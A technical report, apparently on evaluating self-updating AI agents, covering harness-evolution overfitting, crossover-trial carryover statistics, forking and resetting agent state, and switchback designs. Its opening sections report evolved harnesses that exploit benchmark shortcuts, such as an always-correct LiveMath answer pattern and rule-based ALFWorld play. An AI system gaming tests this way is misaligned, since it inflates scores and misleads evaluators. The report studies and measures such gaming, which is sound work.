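Tasks that shaped an update aren't a fair test of it, partly because the update may contain their answers. Wang and colleagues examined the harnesses written for individual tasks and found notes on known bugs, file paths and command sequences from earlier attempts. Such notes will raise the score on the same task but may be useless on any other.

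Second, choosing the best of many candidates also selects for luck. If a search covers 60 harnesses, all exactly as good as the original and each with a 50% chance of answering each of 35 questions correctly, the best will typically score close to 70%. That same harness would score about 50% on a fresh set of questions. This happens even if nobody has written any answers into the harnesses.

Wang and colleagues therefore split the Terminal-Bench tasks into 45 for evolving the harness, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final test. The average success rate on the final test was 63.2% with both the original and the evolved harness. Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed level and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. With only 34 tasks, the test could easily have missed a small improvement, but there was no sign of a large one.

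New tasks can still share a flaw with the old ones. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) found such a flaw in LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions used to evolve the harness, one option was that another answer is correct but a stronger result can be proven. That option was always right, and three systems for evolving harnesses all found this pattern. The same pattern held in the 124 test questions. One small model with an evolved harness correctly answered all 53 test questions that included the option, but only 22 of the other 71.

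ALFWorld, a simulated household in which the agent fetches objects and heats or cleans them, had a similar weakness. One evolved harness grew from 66 lines of code to 503 and stopped using the language model, relying instead on fixed rules about where objects are and what to do with them. It still succeeded in 93.3% of new games.

### Splitting a gain into parts

Ding and colleagues developed a method for estimating how much of a gain comes from shortcuts like these and how much from extra computation. It uses four versions of the agent, all with the same language model:

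- H₀ is the original harness.
- H₀ˢ is the original harness with as much computation as the evolved one uses, for example through repeated attempts.
- Ĥ is the evolved harness.
- Ĥⁿ is the evolved harness with any detected shortcuts disabled.

If S is the score on the tasks used for the search, the three parts are:

Extra computation: T = S(H₀ˢ) − S(H₀)

Overfitting: O = S(Ĥ) − S(Ĥⁿ)

Remainder: G = S(Ĥⁿ) − S(H₀ˢ)

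They add up to the total gain, S(Ĥ) − S(H₀). An AI agent looks for the shortcuts and proposes how to match the computation, and a person reviews both.

A small Qwen model solved 13 more of 48 software tasks with a harness evolved for it than with the original harness. The evolved harness included a warning against patches with 12 or more added lines, based on the small size of the successful fixes in that benchmark. With this rule and its related thresholds disabled, the model solved three fewer tasks. The evolved harness also made 1.44 times as many calls to the model, and allowing three attempts per task instead of two with the original harness let the model solve three more tasks. Ding and colleagues attribute the remaining seven tasks of the gain to more general improvements, such as telling the agent when an edit has failed to change a file.

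The method was applied to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and evolution system, and the gain was statistically significant in 21. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Together they made up more than half of the gain in 14 of the 21. Averaging the published results separately for each benchmark shows how much these figures depend on the tasks.

| Benchmark | Significant gains | Overfitting | Extra computation | Remainder |
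|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 6 | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| LiveMath (mathematics) | 7 | 83% | 7% | 10% |
| CREATE (creative associations) | 3 | 0% | 75% | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 5 | 5% | 6% | 90% |

ALFWorld and LiveMath supply 13 of the 21 results, and both have patterns that a harness can easily exploit. The overall 54% figure would have been much lower with more software tasks. CREATE rewards long lists of varied answers, so evolved harnesses tended to call the model more often.

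The remainder is only an upper bound on the improvement that would carry over to other tasks. It still includes gains from any shortcuts that the audit missed or couldn't disable without breaking the rest of the harness. It can also include luck in picking the best candidate, which neither disabling shortcuts nor matching computation removes. In two of the SWE-bench results, the method assigned the entire gain to the remainder, yet both evolved harnesses did worse than the original on 50 new tasks.

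## How do crossover trials handle effects that carry over?

A crossover trial gives every unit both treatments, one after the other in a random order, instead of comparing an updated unit with a separate control. The unit can be a patient, a hospital or an agent. Doctors use the design for conditions such as asthma and migraine, where a drug relieves the symptoms for a while but doesn't cure the patient. Its main weakness is that the first treatment may still affect the unit when researchers measure the second. For example, the coding agent's repaired test remains after the skill that prompted the repair is removed.

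### Two treatments in two orders

In the simplest crossover trial, called AB/BA, half the units get treatment A and then treatment B, and the other half get B and then A. Let A be a drug and B a placebo.

Each patient in a crossover trial receives both treatments and so serves as their own control. Some patients are much sicker than others, and in a trial with separate groups those differences add noise to the comparison. Researchers running a crossover trial remove them by subtracting each patient's score on treatment B from the same patient's score on treatment A. Li, Yu and colleagues (2015) note in *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* that a crossover trial needs at most half as many people as a trial with separate groups, and usually fewer than half, because two measurements of one person tend to be more alike than measurements of two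 different people.

The saving can be large. Let σ² be the variance between repeated measurements of the same unit, s² the variance between units, and n the number of units in each group. Koner (2024), in *Statistical Methods for Crossover Trials*, gives the variance of the estimated effect under each design:

Crossover trial: σ²/n

Separate groups: 2(s² + σ²)/n

Suppose s is 10 points, σ is 5 points and each group has 20 units. The standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is 1.1 points for the crossover trial and 3.5 for separate groups. A trial with separate groups would need ten times as many units to match the crossover trial's standard error. Even if all units were identical (s = 0), it would need twice as many, because a crossover trial measures every unit twice.

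A period effect is a change between the first period and the second that affects every unit, whichever treatment it gets. For example, patients' hay fever may ease as the summer ends, or an agent's later tasks may be harder. If every unit got A first, we couldn't separate this change from the difference between the treatments, so half the units get B first.

Carryover, the effect of an earlier treatment on outcomes in a later period, is harder to remove.

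### How carryover biases the result

Let m be the average score on B in the first period, d the true effect of A compared with B, p the period effect, and c the carryover from A into the next period. The expected scores are:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 minus period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | m + d | m + p + c | d − p − c |
| BA | m | m + p + d | −p − d |

The usual estimator takes the difference between the two entries in the last column and halves it:

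½[(d − p − c) − (−p − d)] = d − c/2

The period effect cancels, but half of the carryover remains, so the estimate is too low by c/2.

With a baseline of 50, an effect of 10, a period effect of 4 and a carryover of 6, the scores become:

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 1 minus period 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| BA | 50 | 64 | −14 |

The estimated effect is half the difference between 0 and −14, which is 7, although the true effect is 10. The estimate is also the average of two comparisons. In the first period, units on A score 10 points more than units on B. In the second period, the gap is only 4 points because the units now on B are still benefiting from A.

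Other amounts of carryover change only the second score in the AB sequence.

| Carryover from A | AB score in period 2 | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54 | 10 |
| 6 | 60 | 7 |
| 10 (the effect persists in full) | 64 | 5 |
| −6 | 48 | 13 |

When the effect persists in full, the estimate is half the true value. Negative carryover makes a treatment look better than it is. It could arise if patients have withdrawal symptoms after they stop taking a drug, or if an agent's new tool leaves broken files behind. When both treatments carry over, the bias is half the difference between their carryovers, so equal carryovers cancel.

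Researchers can avoid the bias by using only the first period, when there is no earlier treatment to carry over. Comparing 60 with 50 then gives the correct effect of 10. But this amounts to a trial with separate groups, so it has a larger standard error. With the 20 units per sequence assumed above, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 17 using the first period alone. Using both periods, it would run from about 5 to 9, which excludes the true effect.

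The biased estimate can still be closer to the true effect on average. In this example, its typical error from bias and chance combined is 3.2 points, compared with 3.5 for the estimate from the first period alone. With 100 units per sequence, the typical errors would be 3.0 and 1.6 points, because a larger sample reduces chance error but not bias.

A real trial of contact lenses shows the same trade-off. *A note on misspecification in general linear models with correlated errors* (Wang, Cong and colleagues, 2019) analyses visual quality scores, from 0 to 100, from 48 people who tried both a new lens and a control lens. The new lens scored an estimated 24.6 points higher based on the first period alone (standard error 7.4) and 19.9 points higher based on both periods (standard error 4.2). The estimated carryover was 9.5 points, and half of that accounts for the gap between the two results.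 But the carryover estimate had a standard error of 12.9, so the trial couldn't show whether there was any carryover.

Carryover matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a treatment has any effect. Koner reports a condition, derived by Willan and Pater, under which the crossover trial is more likely than its first period alone to detect an effect:

|c/d| < 2 − √(2(1 − ρ))

Here ρ is s²/(s² + σ²), the share of the total variance that comes from differences between units. In the example ρ is 0.8 and the limit is about 1.37, so the crossover trial would be the better test even if the effect persisted in full. But its estimate would then be only half of the true gain, which matters to an operator deciding whether an update is worth its running costs.

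### Waiting for the first treatment to wear off

A washout is a gap or reset meant to remove the effect of an earlier treatment before the next measurement. In a drug trial, it usually means a few days or weeks without treatment, until the first drug has left the body. Li and colleagues examined 83 crossover trials of treatments for glaucoma and raised eye pressure. In 34 of the trials, the researchers reported a washout, and in another 13 they explained why they didn't need one.

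Washouts make a trial longer, and leaving a sick patient untreated may be unethical. They also remove only effects that fade. A vaccine permanently changes the patient, so no washout will restore the starting conditions. Koner notes that a treatment can also change people's behaviour, such as how reliably they take the next drug, and that this change may last long after the drug has gone. *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* (Ren, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends crossover trials for outcomes that are stable or reversible.

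People keep benefiting from some treatments, such as physical training, after they stop. Sparrow, DeMolles and colleagues (2023), in *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson’s disease*, reanalysed a trial that compared three months of balance exercises with usual care. The table gives average scores on a balance test.

| Sequence | At the start | After period 1 | After period 2 |
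|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, then usual care (7 people) | 21.4 | 25.0 | 24.1 |
| Usual care, then exercise (9 people) | 20.6 | 20.2 | 22.3 |

The people who exercised first kept most of their gain through the months of usual care. From these averages, the standard crossover estimator gives an effect of 1.5 points, but the first period alone gives 4.8, or 4.0 after subtracting the starting scores. The trial was small, and the group that exercised second also gained less from the exercises, so carryover may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is what one would expect if people learned to balance better and didn't forget.

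In an analytic washout, researchers switch treatments without a break and discard the measurements from the start of each period. Suppose that periods last four weeks and that the carryover is 8 points in the first week after the switch, then 4, 2 and 1. The average carryover is 3.75 points, which biases the estimate by about −1.9. Dropping the first two weeks of each period reduces the average carryover to 1.5 and the bias to about −0.8, but it also discards half of the data. The method also gives a slow-acting treatment time to reach its full effect. Like a real washout, it can't remove an effect that doesn't fade. For example, the repaired test would still be there even if an evaluator ignored the first ten tasks after hiding the coding agent's skill.

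### Why testing for carryover first made things worse

For many years, textbooks recommended a two-stage procedure that James Grizzle proposed in 1965. Researchers first tested for carryover. If they found none, they analyzed the data from both periods, and if they found some, they analyzed only the data from the first.

The carryover test adds each unit's two scores and compares the totals between the AB and BA orders. Every unit gets both treatments, so the order should affect the total only through carryover. In the worked example, the AB units total 120 and the BA units total 114, so the carryover is 6.

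This test compares different units with each other, so it has little power. With 20 units per sequence and the same variances as before, its standard error is 6.7 points, which is larger than the carryover. Researchers usually ran the test at the 10% significance level to make it more sensitive, but even then it would detect this carryover only about 23% of the time. The rest of the time, they would use the biased estimate.

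In 1989, Peter Freeman showed that the procedure also fails when there is no carryover. According to Koner, Freeman's simulations found more false positives than the chosen significance level allows, and the excess grew with the size of the carryover. In *Large-Sample Confidence Intervals for the Treatment Difference in a Two-Period Crossover Trial*, Kabaila and Giri (2008) add that Freeman found the confidence intervals contained the true effect far less often than they should. They quote his conclusion that the procedure "is too potentially misleading to be of practical use".

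*Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) reports a simulation of 1,000 trials with 24 patients each, in which the treatments were equally good and nothing carried over. A test at the 5% level should be significant in about 50 of these trials by chance. Using both periods gave 50 significant results and using only the first gave 53, but the two-stage procedure gave 91. The carryover test was significant in 99 trials, so the procedure used only the first period in those. It then found a treatment effect that didn't exist in 48 of the 99, a false-positive rate of almost 50%.

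For example, suppose neither treatment has any effect, but by chance the units in the AB group are 5 points better than those in the BA group. The period effect is still 4.

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 55 | 59 | 114 |
| BA | 50 | 54 | 104 |

Both groups improve by 4 points, so the usual estimator correctly gives zero. But the totals differ by 10, which looks like carryover. Researchers who then use only first-period data will find an effect of 5 points, all of it due to the unequal groups. The first-period estimate always equals the usual estimate plus half the difference in totals, so the same difference that triggers the carryover test also moves the first-period estimate away from the usual one.

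Adding periods doesn't make this kind of pre-test safe. *The performance of a two-stage analysis of ABAB/BABA crossover trials* (2011) examined a similar procedure for four-period trials, where researchers can test for carryover within units. Depending on the amount of carryover, a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true effect as little as 47% of the time, and larger samples didn't raise that minimum.

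The practice has lasted anyway, and Senn (2022), in *Viewpoint*, was still arguing against it more than 30 years after Freeman's paper. In *A double-blind placebo-controlled cross-over clinical trial of DONepezil In Posterior cortical atrophy*, researchers tested for carryover by comparing patients' scores just before each treatment. They found it on one measure, a calculation test, and used only the first period for that measure. Senn points out in *The AB/BA crossover* that these extra baseline scores don't solve the problem either.

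Freeman recommended a Bayesian analysis by Andrew Grieve, in which researchers state their beliefs about carryover in advance and then update them using the data. Grieve has since said, in a reply to Senn's 2020 article, that the method has a major flaw. It treats carryover and the treatment effect as unrelated, although a treatment with a small effect is unlikely to have a large carryover effect.

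Kabaila and Giri devised a confidence interval that is narrower when the data suggest no carryover and still contains the true effect 95% of the time. They found that, with large samples and a limit on how wide the interval could get, researchers who weren't sure about carryover did better to replace the crossover trial with one that measured twice as many units once each, for the same total number of measurements. This held for every case they examined in which the variance between units was up to about 11.6 times the variance within them. In the worked example, the ratio is 4.

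Senn advises using knowledge of the treatment to judge whether carryover is likely, and designing the trial so that it isn't. He concludes in *The controversy over the AB/BA design* that an adequate washout is the only defence.

### Adding sequences or periods

An AB/BA trial produces only four average scores, too few to separate carryover from other explanations. Scores that suggest carryover could also arise because A works less well in the second period, or because the two groups differed from the start. A trial with more sequences provides more comparisons.

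Balaam's design, from 1968, keeps two periods but uses all four possible sequences: AA, AB, BA and BB. The table shows the results it would give in two situations. In the first, A adds 10 points while a unit is receiving it and 6 points in the next period, whichever treatment follows. In the second, A is a skill that the agent keeps permanently, and installing it again adds nothing.

| Sequence | Period 1 | Period 2, carryover of 6 | Period 2, permanent skill |
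|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 60 | 70 | 64 |
| AB | 60 | 60 | 64 |
| BA | 50 | 64 | 64 |
| BB | 50 | 54 | 54 |

In the first situation, comparing AA with AB gives an effect of 10 for A in the second period, and so does comparing BA with BB. Comparing AB with BB gives the carryover of 6.

In the second situation, A adds 10 points in the second period for units that started with B and nothing for units that started with A. AB scores 10 points more than BB, so the whole effect has carried over. An AB/BA trial alone would have estimated an effect of 5 points and could not have shown that the benefit was permanent.

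Each of these comparisons uses only half of the units. But AA and AB start with the same treatment, as do BA and BB, so researchers can subtract each unit's first score and keep some of the precision of comparing a unit with itself.

Researchers can also add a third period and use the sequences ABB and BAA, in which each treatment follows itself as often as it follows the other. *Multivariate Analysis of Data From Crossover Clinical Trials* calls such a design "strongly balanced" and notes that researchers can build one by repeating the last period of a balanced design. Suppose carryover again adds 6 points in the period after A, and the baseline rises by another 4 points in period 3.

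| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABB | 60 | 60 | 58 |
| BAA | 50 | 64 | 74 |
| Gap (ABB minus BAA) | 10 | −4 | −16 |

No unit changes treatment between periods 2 and 3, so the gap changes only because of carryover. It falls by 12, from −4 to −16, and half of that fall is the carryover, 6. The treatment effect is half the first gap minus a quarter of each of the other two, which is 5 + 1 + 4 = 10. Differences between units cancel in both calculations, and the variance of the estimated effect is 0.75σ²/n, lower than for AB/BA. However, the trial takes longer and costs more, and more patients may drop out.

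The method assumes that carryover lasts for one period and is the same whichever treatment follows. A permanent skill breaks both assumptions. With the same baselines, the scores would be 60, 64 and 68 under ABB, and 50, 64 and 68 under BAA. The gaps are 10, 0 and 0, so the formulas would give an effect of 5, which is half the true effect, and a carryover of zero, even though the entire effect carried over.

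Researchers can use more complicated models, for example with one carryover effect when a treatment follows itself and another when it follows a different treatment. But they generally have to choose the form of the carryover before they analyse the data. Senn argues in *Is the ‘simple carry‐over’ model useful?* that the usual models give no guaranteed protection when carryover is appreciable, and are no substitute for a trial with little carryover.

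### Which assumptions fail for a unit that learns

Jiang and Ding state these assumptions for crossover designs without relying on a particular statistical model. They first assume that a unit's score doesn't depend on treatments it has yet to receive, and then consider two further assumptions.

Limited carryover means that a unit's score depends only on its last k treatments, including the current one. If k is 1, there is no carryover. If k is 2, the previous treatment may also matter, which most of the literature calls "first-order" carryover. Readers should check which numbering a study uses, because "no more than first-order carryover" allows one period of carryover in the usual numbering but none in Jiang and Ding's.

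Effects are time-invariant if the difference in scores between any two recent treatment histories stays the same over time, even if the scores themselves rise or fall.

The table shows what researchers can estimate without bias from an AB/BA trial, depending on what they are willing to assume.

| Assumptions | What the trial can estimate |
|---|---|
| Neither | The effect in period 1 |
| No carryover (k = 1) | The effect in period 1 and the effect in period 2, separately |
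| No carryover and time-invariant effects | One common effect, using both periods |

With all four of Balaam's sequences, researchers can estimate the effects in both periods and the carryover without either assumption. But a long trial can include only a few of the many possible sequences, so researchers have to rely on assumptions for the rest.

Jiang and Ding list learning and adaptation among the things that can break the first assumption, even with a washout. A self-updating agent is one such case. Suppose an evaluator shows the coding agent its testing skill for 20 tasks and hides it for the next 20. The repaired tests and any memories the agent wrote while using the skill remain. These may affect every later task, so no small value of k would be correct.

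The second assumption can fail even if the first holds. Harder tasks don't bias the comparison if they lower the score equally with and without the skill. But the skill's benefit may change, as it did in the earlier examples when the team replaced its test command or the agent had a memory about checking its work.

Some updates may satisfy both assumptions well enough. If a prompt only makes the agent's final messages shorter, and the agent saves nothing from one task to the next, an evaluator can turn the prompt on and off and expect little carryover. If an update changes what the agent saves or learns, only the first-period comparison in an AB/BA trial avoids both assumptions.

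Comparing only the first period may require fewer units with agents than with patients. It required ten times as many units in the example because patients differ from the start. Copies of one agent start out identical, so it could require closer to twice as many if the evaluator can make such copies or restore the agent to an earlier state.

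## Can an agent be returned to its state before the update?

An evaluator can usually restore the agent, because it consists of files and running programs, but the world it has acted on is harder to restore. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, notes that "medical treatments cannot be undone", whereas researchers can ask a language model the same question again as if for the first time.

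An evaluator can save the agent's state, make two copies and give the update to only one of them. The pair is called a fork. A drug trial cannot do this because a patient cannot be copied.

### Forking the coding agent

For the testing skill, a fork would work like this:

1. Stop the agent after task 40, when no command is still running.
2. Save its harness, its workspace, any conversation that continues into the next task and any running programs. Record the exact version and settings of the language model.
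3. Start two copies from the save in separate sandboxes (isolated computing environments), so that neither can touch the other's files.
4. Install the skill in one copy.
5. Give both copies tasks 41 to 100 in the same order, over the same period and with the same token limit.
6. On each task, subtract the score of the copy without the skill from the score of the copy with it, then average the differences.

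At the start the copies differ only in the skill, so any later gap between them comes from the skill or from chance. Nothing carries over from one copy to the other, so the estimate avoids the bias of the AB/BA estimator. The fork estimates the skill's total effect if both copies may keep updating themselves, and its direct effect if neither may. A third copy, also without the skill, is a useful check because the gap between the two untreated copies shows how much difference chance alone can produce.

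Step 5 requires testing both versions in the same period because their surroundings change too. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026), a method for evolving harnesses, always tested the old and new harness in the same time window so that a change in the computing infrastructure wouldn't be mistaken for a gain. On command-line tasks, it also rebuilt the sandboxes between the two tests.

Waiting for the skill's effect to fade, as in a washout, would defeat the purpose, because the evaluator wants to measure the lasting effect. The skill might still help at task 100, and if its benefit disappears by task 80, the evaluator needs to observe that. Restoring the saved state leaves the updated copy alone and provides a comparison missing from the log, an agent that reached task 41 with the same history but never got the skill.

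### Forking at several points

Following a single fork for long enough shows how an effect grows or fades. In the earlier example, the skill's effect fell from +8 points to −1 over four blocks of 15 tasks. The curve alone doesn't explain the decline. The team may have replaced the test command specified in the skill, or the agent may have filled its memory with bad notes while using the skill.

To find out, the evaluator can also save the copy without the skill after tasks 55, 70 and 85, and install the skill in each saved version. Results from the last block would then distinguish between the two explanations. The table gives each copy's lead, in points, over the copy that never had the skill.

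| Tasks 86–100 | If the new test command is to blame | If the bad notes are to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Skill installed after task 40 | −1 | −1 |
| Skill installed after task 85 | −1 | +8 |

The extra forks cost 90 more task attempts, or 210 in total instead of 120.

Both copies get the same tasks, so a fork leaves out any effect that the update has on which tasks arrive.

### Three levels of reset

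Suppose nobody saved the agent's state before task 41, and the evaluator tries to recreate it later. How much has to go back?

| What the evaluator resets | What can escape |
|---|---|
| The updated file only | Other notes that the agent wrote, or didn't write, because of the update |
| The whole harness | Files in the workspace, running programs, websites and databases |
| The outside world as well | People's expectations, messages already sent, changes to a hosted model |

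Deleting the file is the easiest option and often misleads. In the earlier example, the testing skill's total effect was only 4 points, because an agent with the skill was less likely to write itself a memory about checking its work. Now delete the skill from that agent. It still has only a 20% chance of holding the memory, and until it writes more notes its success rate will be 53.2%, down from 60.2%. The evaluator would see a drop of 7 points and overstate the skill's value, because the agent has lost the skill and never learned the lesson that would have replaced it. The error can run the other way if the skill led the agent to write useful notes that survive the deletion. (Deleting one of several updates does show what it contributes to the present harness, which is a separate question.)

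Restoring the whole saved harness returns the agent to its state before the update, provided the save is complete. A reset can easily miss something. The rewind feature in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restores files that the agent changed with its editing tools, but not files changed by command-line instructions, and usually not edits by helper agents working in the background. Users can also restore the code but keep the conversation, which leaves the agent with its record of what it did. Anthropic describes the feature as quick recovery within a session and recommends version control for a permanent history.

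Restoring a perfect copy of the harness still leaves the repaired test in the coding agent's workspace. Restoring a copy of the workspace as well solves this, but running programs need special handling. Many agents work in Docker containers, a common kind of sandbox, and *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) points out that saving a container and relaunching it loses whatever was in its memory. Its system clones the processes, memory, files and network state together. A clone may still inherit a connection to another computer that no longer works. *DeltaBox* (2026) keeps the connections to the language model in a separate process outside the saved copy.

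Remote services are even harder to restore, because the evaluator doesn't own them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that cleans a database and writes a local report on its changes. Restoring only the local files removes the report but leaves the database altered. The paper's system records an action that undoes each change and, on a reset, runs these actions in reverse order. It rejects any request it can't undo. The prototype does this for databases, and the guarantee that a reset works assumes that nobody else is changing the same data.

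An undo log can return one agent to an earlier state, but it can't give two copies of the agent separate versions of the same database. Guo and colleagues therefore bar the forked copy from using a service unless that service can create independent branches. Their rollback also deliberately keeps the agent's conversation so that the agent can learn from failed attempts. That is sensible for an agent at work, but an evaluator would have to restore the conversation to its earlier state too, or the copy meant to lack the update would still remember it.

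Software can't reset the people who work with the agent. A colleague who trusts the agent's tested work may review it less closely, and will keep doing so after the skill is removed. A hosted model, which runs on its provider's servers, may also change between the save and the restore. Running both copies at the same time means they use the same model version, so the comparison stays fair, but the result applies to the new model and may differ from the skill's effect on the old one.

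### How much precision pairing adds

Because both copies attempt the same tasks, a hard task tends to lower both scores and largely cancels out of the difference. Let n be the number of tasks, ρ the correlation between the two copies' scores, and σ² the variance of one copy's score from task to task. (This σ² includes differences in difficulty as well as evaluation noise.) If both copies have the same variance, the variance of one difference is σ² + σ² − 2ρσ². Averaging n independent differences gives:

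2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With success rates of 60% and 52%, σ² is about 0.245. The table shows the standard error for 60 tasks and the number of tasks needed to reduce it to 4 points, which is half the skill's effect.

| Correlation ρ | Standard error, 60 tasks | Tasks needed for 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate sets of tasks) | 9.0 points | 306 |
| 0.5 | 6.4 points | 153 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 points | 61 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in variance, since the evaluator collects no extra data, and recommends publishing the correlation along with the scores. Wang found that on many benchmarks the variance of the difference between two models is about equal to the variance of one model's score, which corresponds to a ρ of roughly 0.5. Two copies of one agent might have a higher correlation than the different models Wang compared.

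Comparing two copies of an agent on the same tasks won't necessarily give a much more precise result. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of passing every task, the correlation between their results, ρ, is zero even though the copies are identical. Averaging over repeated attempts reduces this randomness. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and repeated attempts. For a forked agent, a repeat means running both copies through the task stream again from the saved state, because each attempt changes the state in which the next task begins.

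The formula also assumes that the differences are independent. One bad note at task 42 can spoil twenty later tasks, and 60 tasks then provide less information than 60 independent ones would. The standard error doesn't account for how the result might differ if the whole updating process were run again.

The evaluator could also give the copies the same random numbers. A language model draws each token at random from a list of probabilities, and a random seed fixes the numbers used in the draws. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, gave different models the same random numbers and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. Sharing the numbers doesn't change the average scores, but it reduces the variance of the difference between the copies' scores by twice the covariance it creates between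 them.

But Corvelo Benz and colleagues proved this reduction in variance for only two simple settings with one-token answers, and in one of them the models have to be similar enough. The testing skill changes the text the model reads, so it changes the probabilities from the first token onwards. Once one copy writes a command to run the tests and the other declares the task finished, the same random numbers feed into unrelated choices. Shared seeds can therefore keep the two copies aligned at the beginning of a task, but rarely throughout a long one.

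### A robot harness and its frozen policy

The largest comparison of this kind in this report comes from *DynaHarness* (2026), which describes a harness for a robot arm. A small language model plans each step, a rule-based monitor carries it out with a library of skills, and a trained movement policy can take over when the skills fail. Over many rounds, the researchers traced failures to particular components, revised those components and tested the revisions from the same starting scenes.

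The control was the movement policy alone, frozen throughout. The main test used 40 cells, each combining a simulated household task with a changed instruction or moved objects. The harness and the policy each made 20 attempts per cell, with matching seeds so that both started from the same scenes. By round 30, the harness had gained five or more successes over the policy in 27 cells and lost a few in three. Seven cells stayed at zero. The final harness succeeded in 74.25% of its 800 attempts, compared with 16.2% for the policy.

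The researchers had used those scenes to choose their revisions, so they froze the system and generated 800 new scenes for the same cells. The harness succeeded in 75.2% of the new scenes and the policy in 17.5%. On 261 official scenes that nobody had inspected, the figures were 77.0% and 16.5%. These runs confirm the gain for new starting positions but not for new tasks.

They also measure the whole harness rather than any single update. Before it evolved, the harness scored 13.9% on an earlier set of scenes, below the policy's 17.1%, so its advantage came from the later development. On the new scenes, four saved versions from successive stages scored 60.9%, 65.9%, 74.2% and 75.2%. The one-point gain at the last stage could easily be due to chance.

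An overloaded computer nearly spoiled the confirmation. The final harness at first recorded only 472 successes in 800 attempts, with 187 attempts flagged for technical faults. The researchers reran every job from that computer elsewhere, including the successful ones, and the total rose to 602. A revision to a recovery skill also looked worse at first. It scored 70.75% in a full round, against 72.75% recorded earlier for the existing version, with nearly all the losses in one group of tasks. When the researchers later ran both versions on that group in a matched comparison, each scored 76.5%.

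The published counts also show how much pairing helps as the two arms become more alike. The correlations and standard errors below are calculated from those counts, assuming each attempt is independent.

| Full harness compared with | Only the full harness succeeded | Only the other succeeded | ρ | Standard error, paired | Standard error, unpaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy, new scenes | 473 | 11 | 0.18 | 1.8 points | 2.0 points |
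| Same skills, less flexible control | 89 | 8 | 0.74 | 1.2 points | 2.3 points |
| A second run of the same program | 5 | 6 | 0.96 | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |

Pairing halved the error when only the control rules differed, but it hardly reduced the error in the comparison with the frozen policy, which failed at most tasks regardless of the scene. The near-perfect agreement in the last row is largely due to the harness's fixed rules, and a coding agent that writes thousands of tokens per task would probably vary more. Attempts in the same cell tend to succeed or fail together. When the researchers allowed for this, the 95% interval for the 10-point gain over less flexible control widened from 8–12 points to 3–18.

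*DynaHarness* also includes a true mid-task fork. Some faults appear only in a state that the robot has already created, such as a mug left on a plate, so restarting from a clean scene would miss them. The experiment restored saved states from failing attempts and compared the original continuation with an alternative action. Only the alternative succeeded in 22 cases, and only the original in 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a further test on new scenes, one alternative did as well as the original continuation (22.2% each), and another did worse (7.1% against 19.0%).

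## What if a deployed agent cannot be copied or reset?

In a fork, two copies of an agent do the same tasks, which is often impossible in live use. If the coding agent fixes code and answers bug reports in its team's only repository and issue tracker, two copies would overwrite each other's changes, and customers would get two replies to each bug report. The operator could confine one copy to a sandbox, but then nobody would review its work or build on it, so it would no longer face live conditions.

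Outside systems that keep records cause a similar problem. *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (Missault, Masoero and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an online shop testing a new name for a product. If the shop shows the new name to only half of its visitors, search engines may encounter two versions of the same product, and the test won't reliably measure how the name affects search rankings.

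An operator who cannot copy or reset an agent can turn the update on and off in the one running agent, or compare many separate agents that do different work. Statisticians developed designs for both to use with ride-hailing companies, online shops and patients. No published trial appears to have tested these designs on a self-updating agent, so the case for using them here rests on argument. Recent studies of agents' memory ran offline. *Memory Matters, but Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested memory on 40 tasks and leaves evaluation in production to its next phase. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) warns that agents are moving rapidly into production without anyone measuring the harm that memory can do, but its main test, of 13,500 attempts, used a purpose-built set of tasks.

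### Switching one agent on and off

In a switchback design, the evaluator divides a system's running time into blocks and tosses a coin before each one to decide whether the whole system gets the treatment. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) describes a ride-hailing company that compares fares of $2 and $2.20 per mile by charging everyone in a city the same fare for 1,000 requests at a time. Charging riders different fares at the same time would distort the comparison, because the riders share the same drivers.

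For the coding agent, a block could be 20 tasks, with the testing skill visible or hidden throughout. The evaluator wants to know how success with the skill always visible would differ from success with it always hidden, and needs two assumptions to find out:

- Later coin tosses don't affect earlier tasks. This would fail if the team knew the schedule and saved its hardest bugs for a block with the skill.
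- Carryover lasts for at most m tasks. A task's outcome then depends only on the condition during that task and the m tasks before it.

The evaluator counts an outcome only if the agent has been under one condition for all of those m + 1 tasks. With m = 5, this means dropping the first five tasks of each 20-task block, or a quarter of the data. In fact the evaluator can keep more, because the condition changes at only about half of the block boundaries. Hu (2026), in *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks*, gives a formula for the usable share:

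E[max(R − m, 0)] / E[R]

Here R is the length of an unbroken run under one condition, and E is the average. If the conditions strictly alternate, every run lasts 20 tasks and the usable share is 15/20, or 75%. If coin tosses decide the conditions, runs average 40 tasks and the share is 35/40, or 87.5%.

Coin tosses also protect against regular cycles. Hu points out that if a ride-hailing company switched between two prices every hour, the period from 8 to 9 in the morning would get the same price every day, and the company could mistake the effect of rush hour for an effect of the price.

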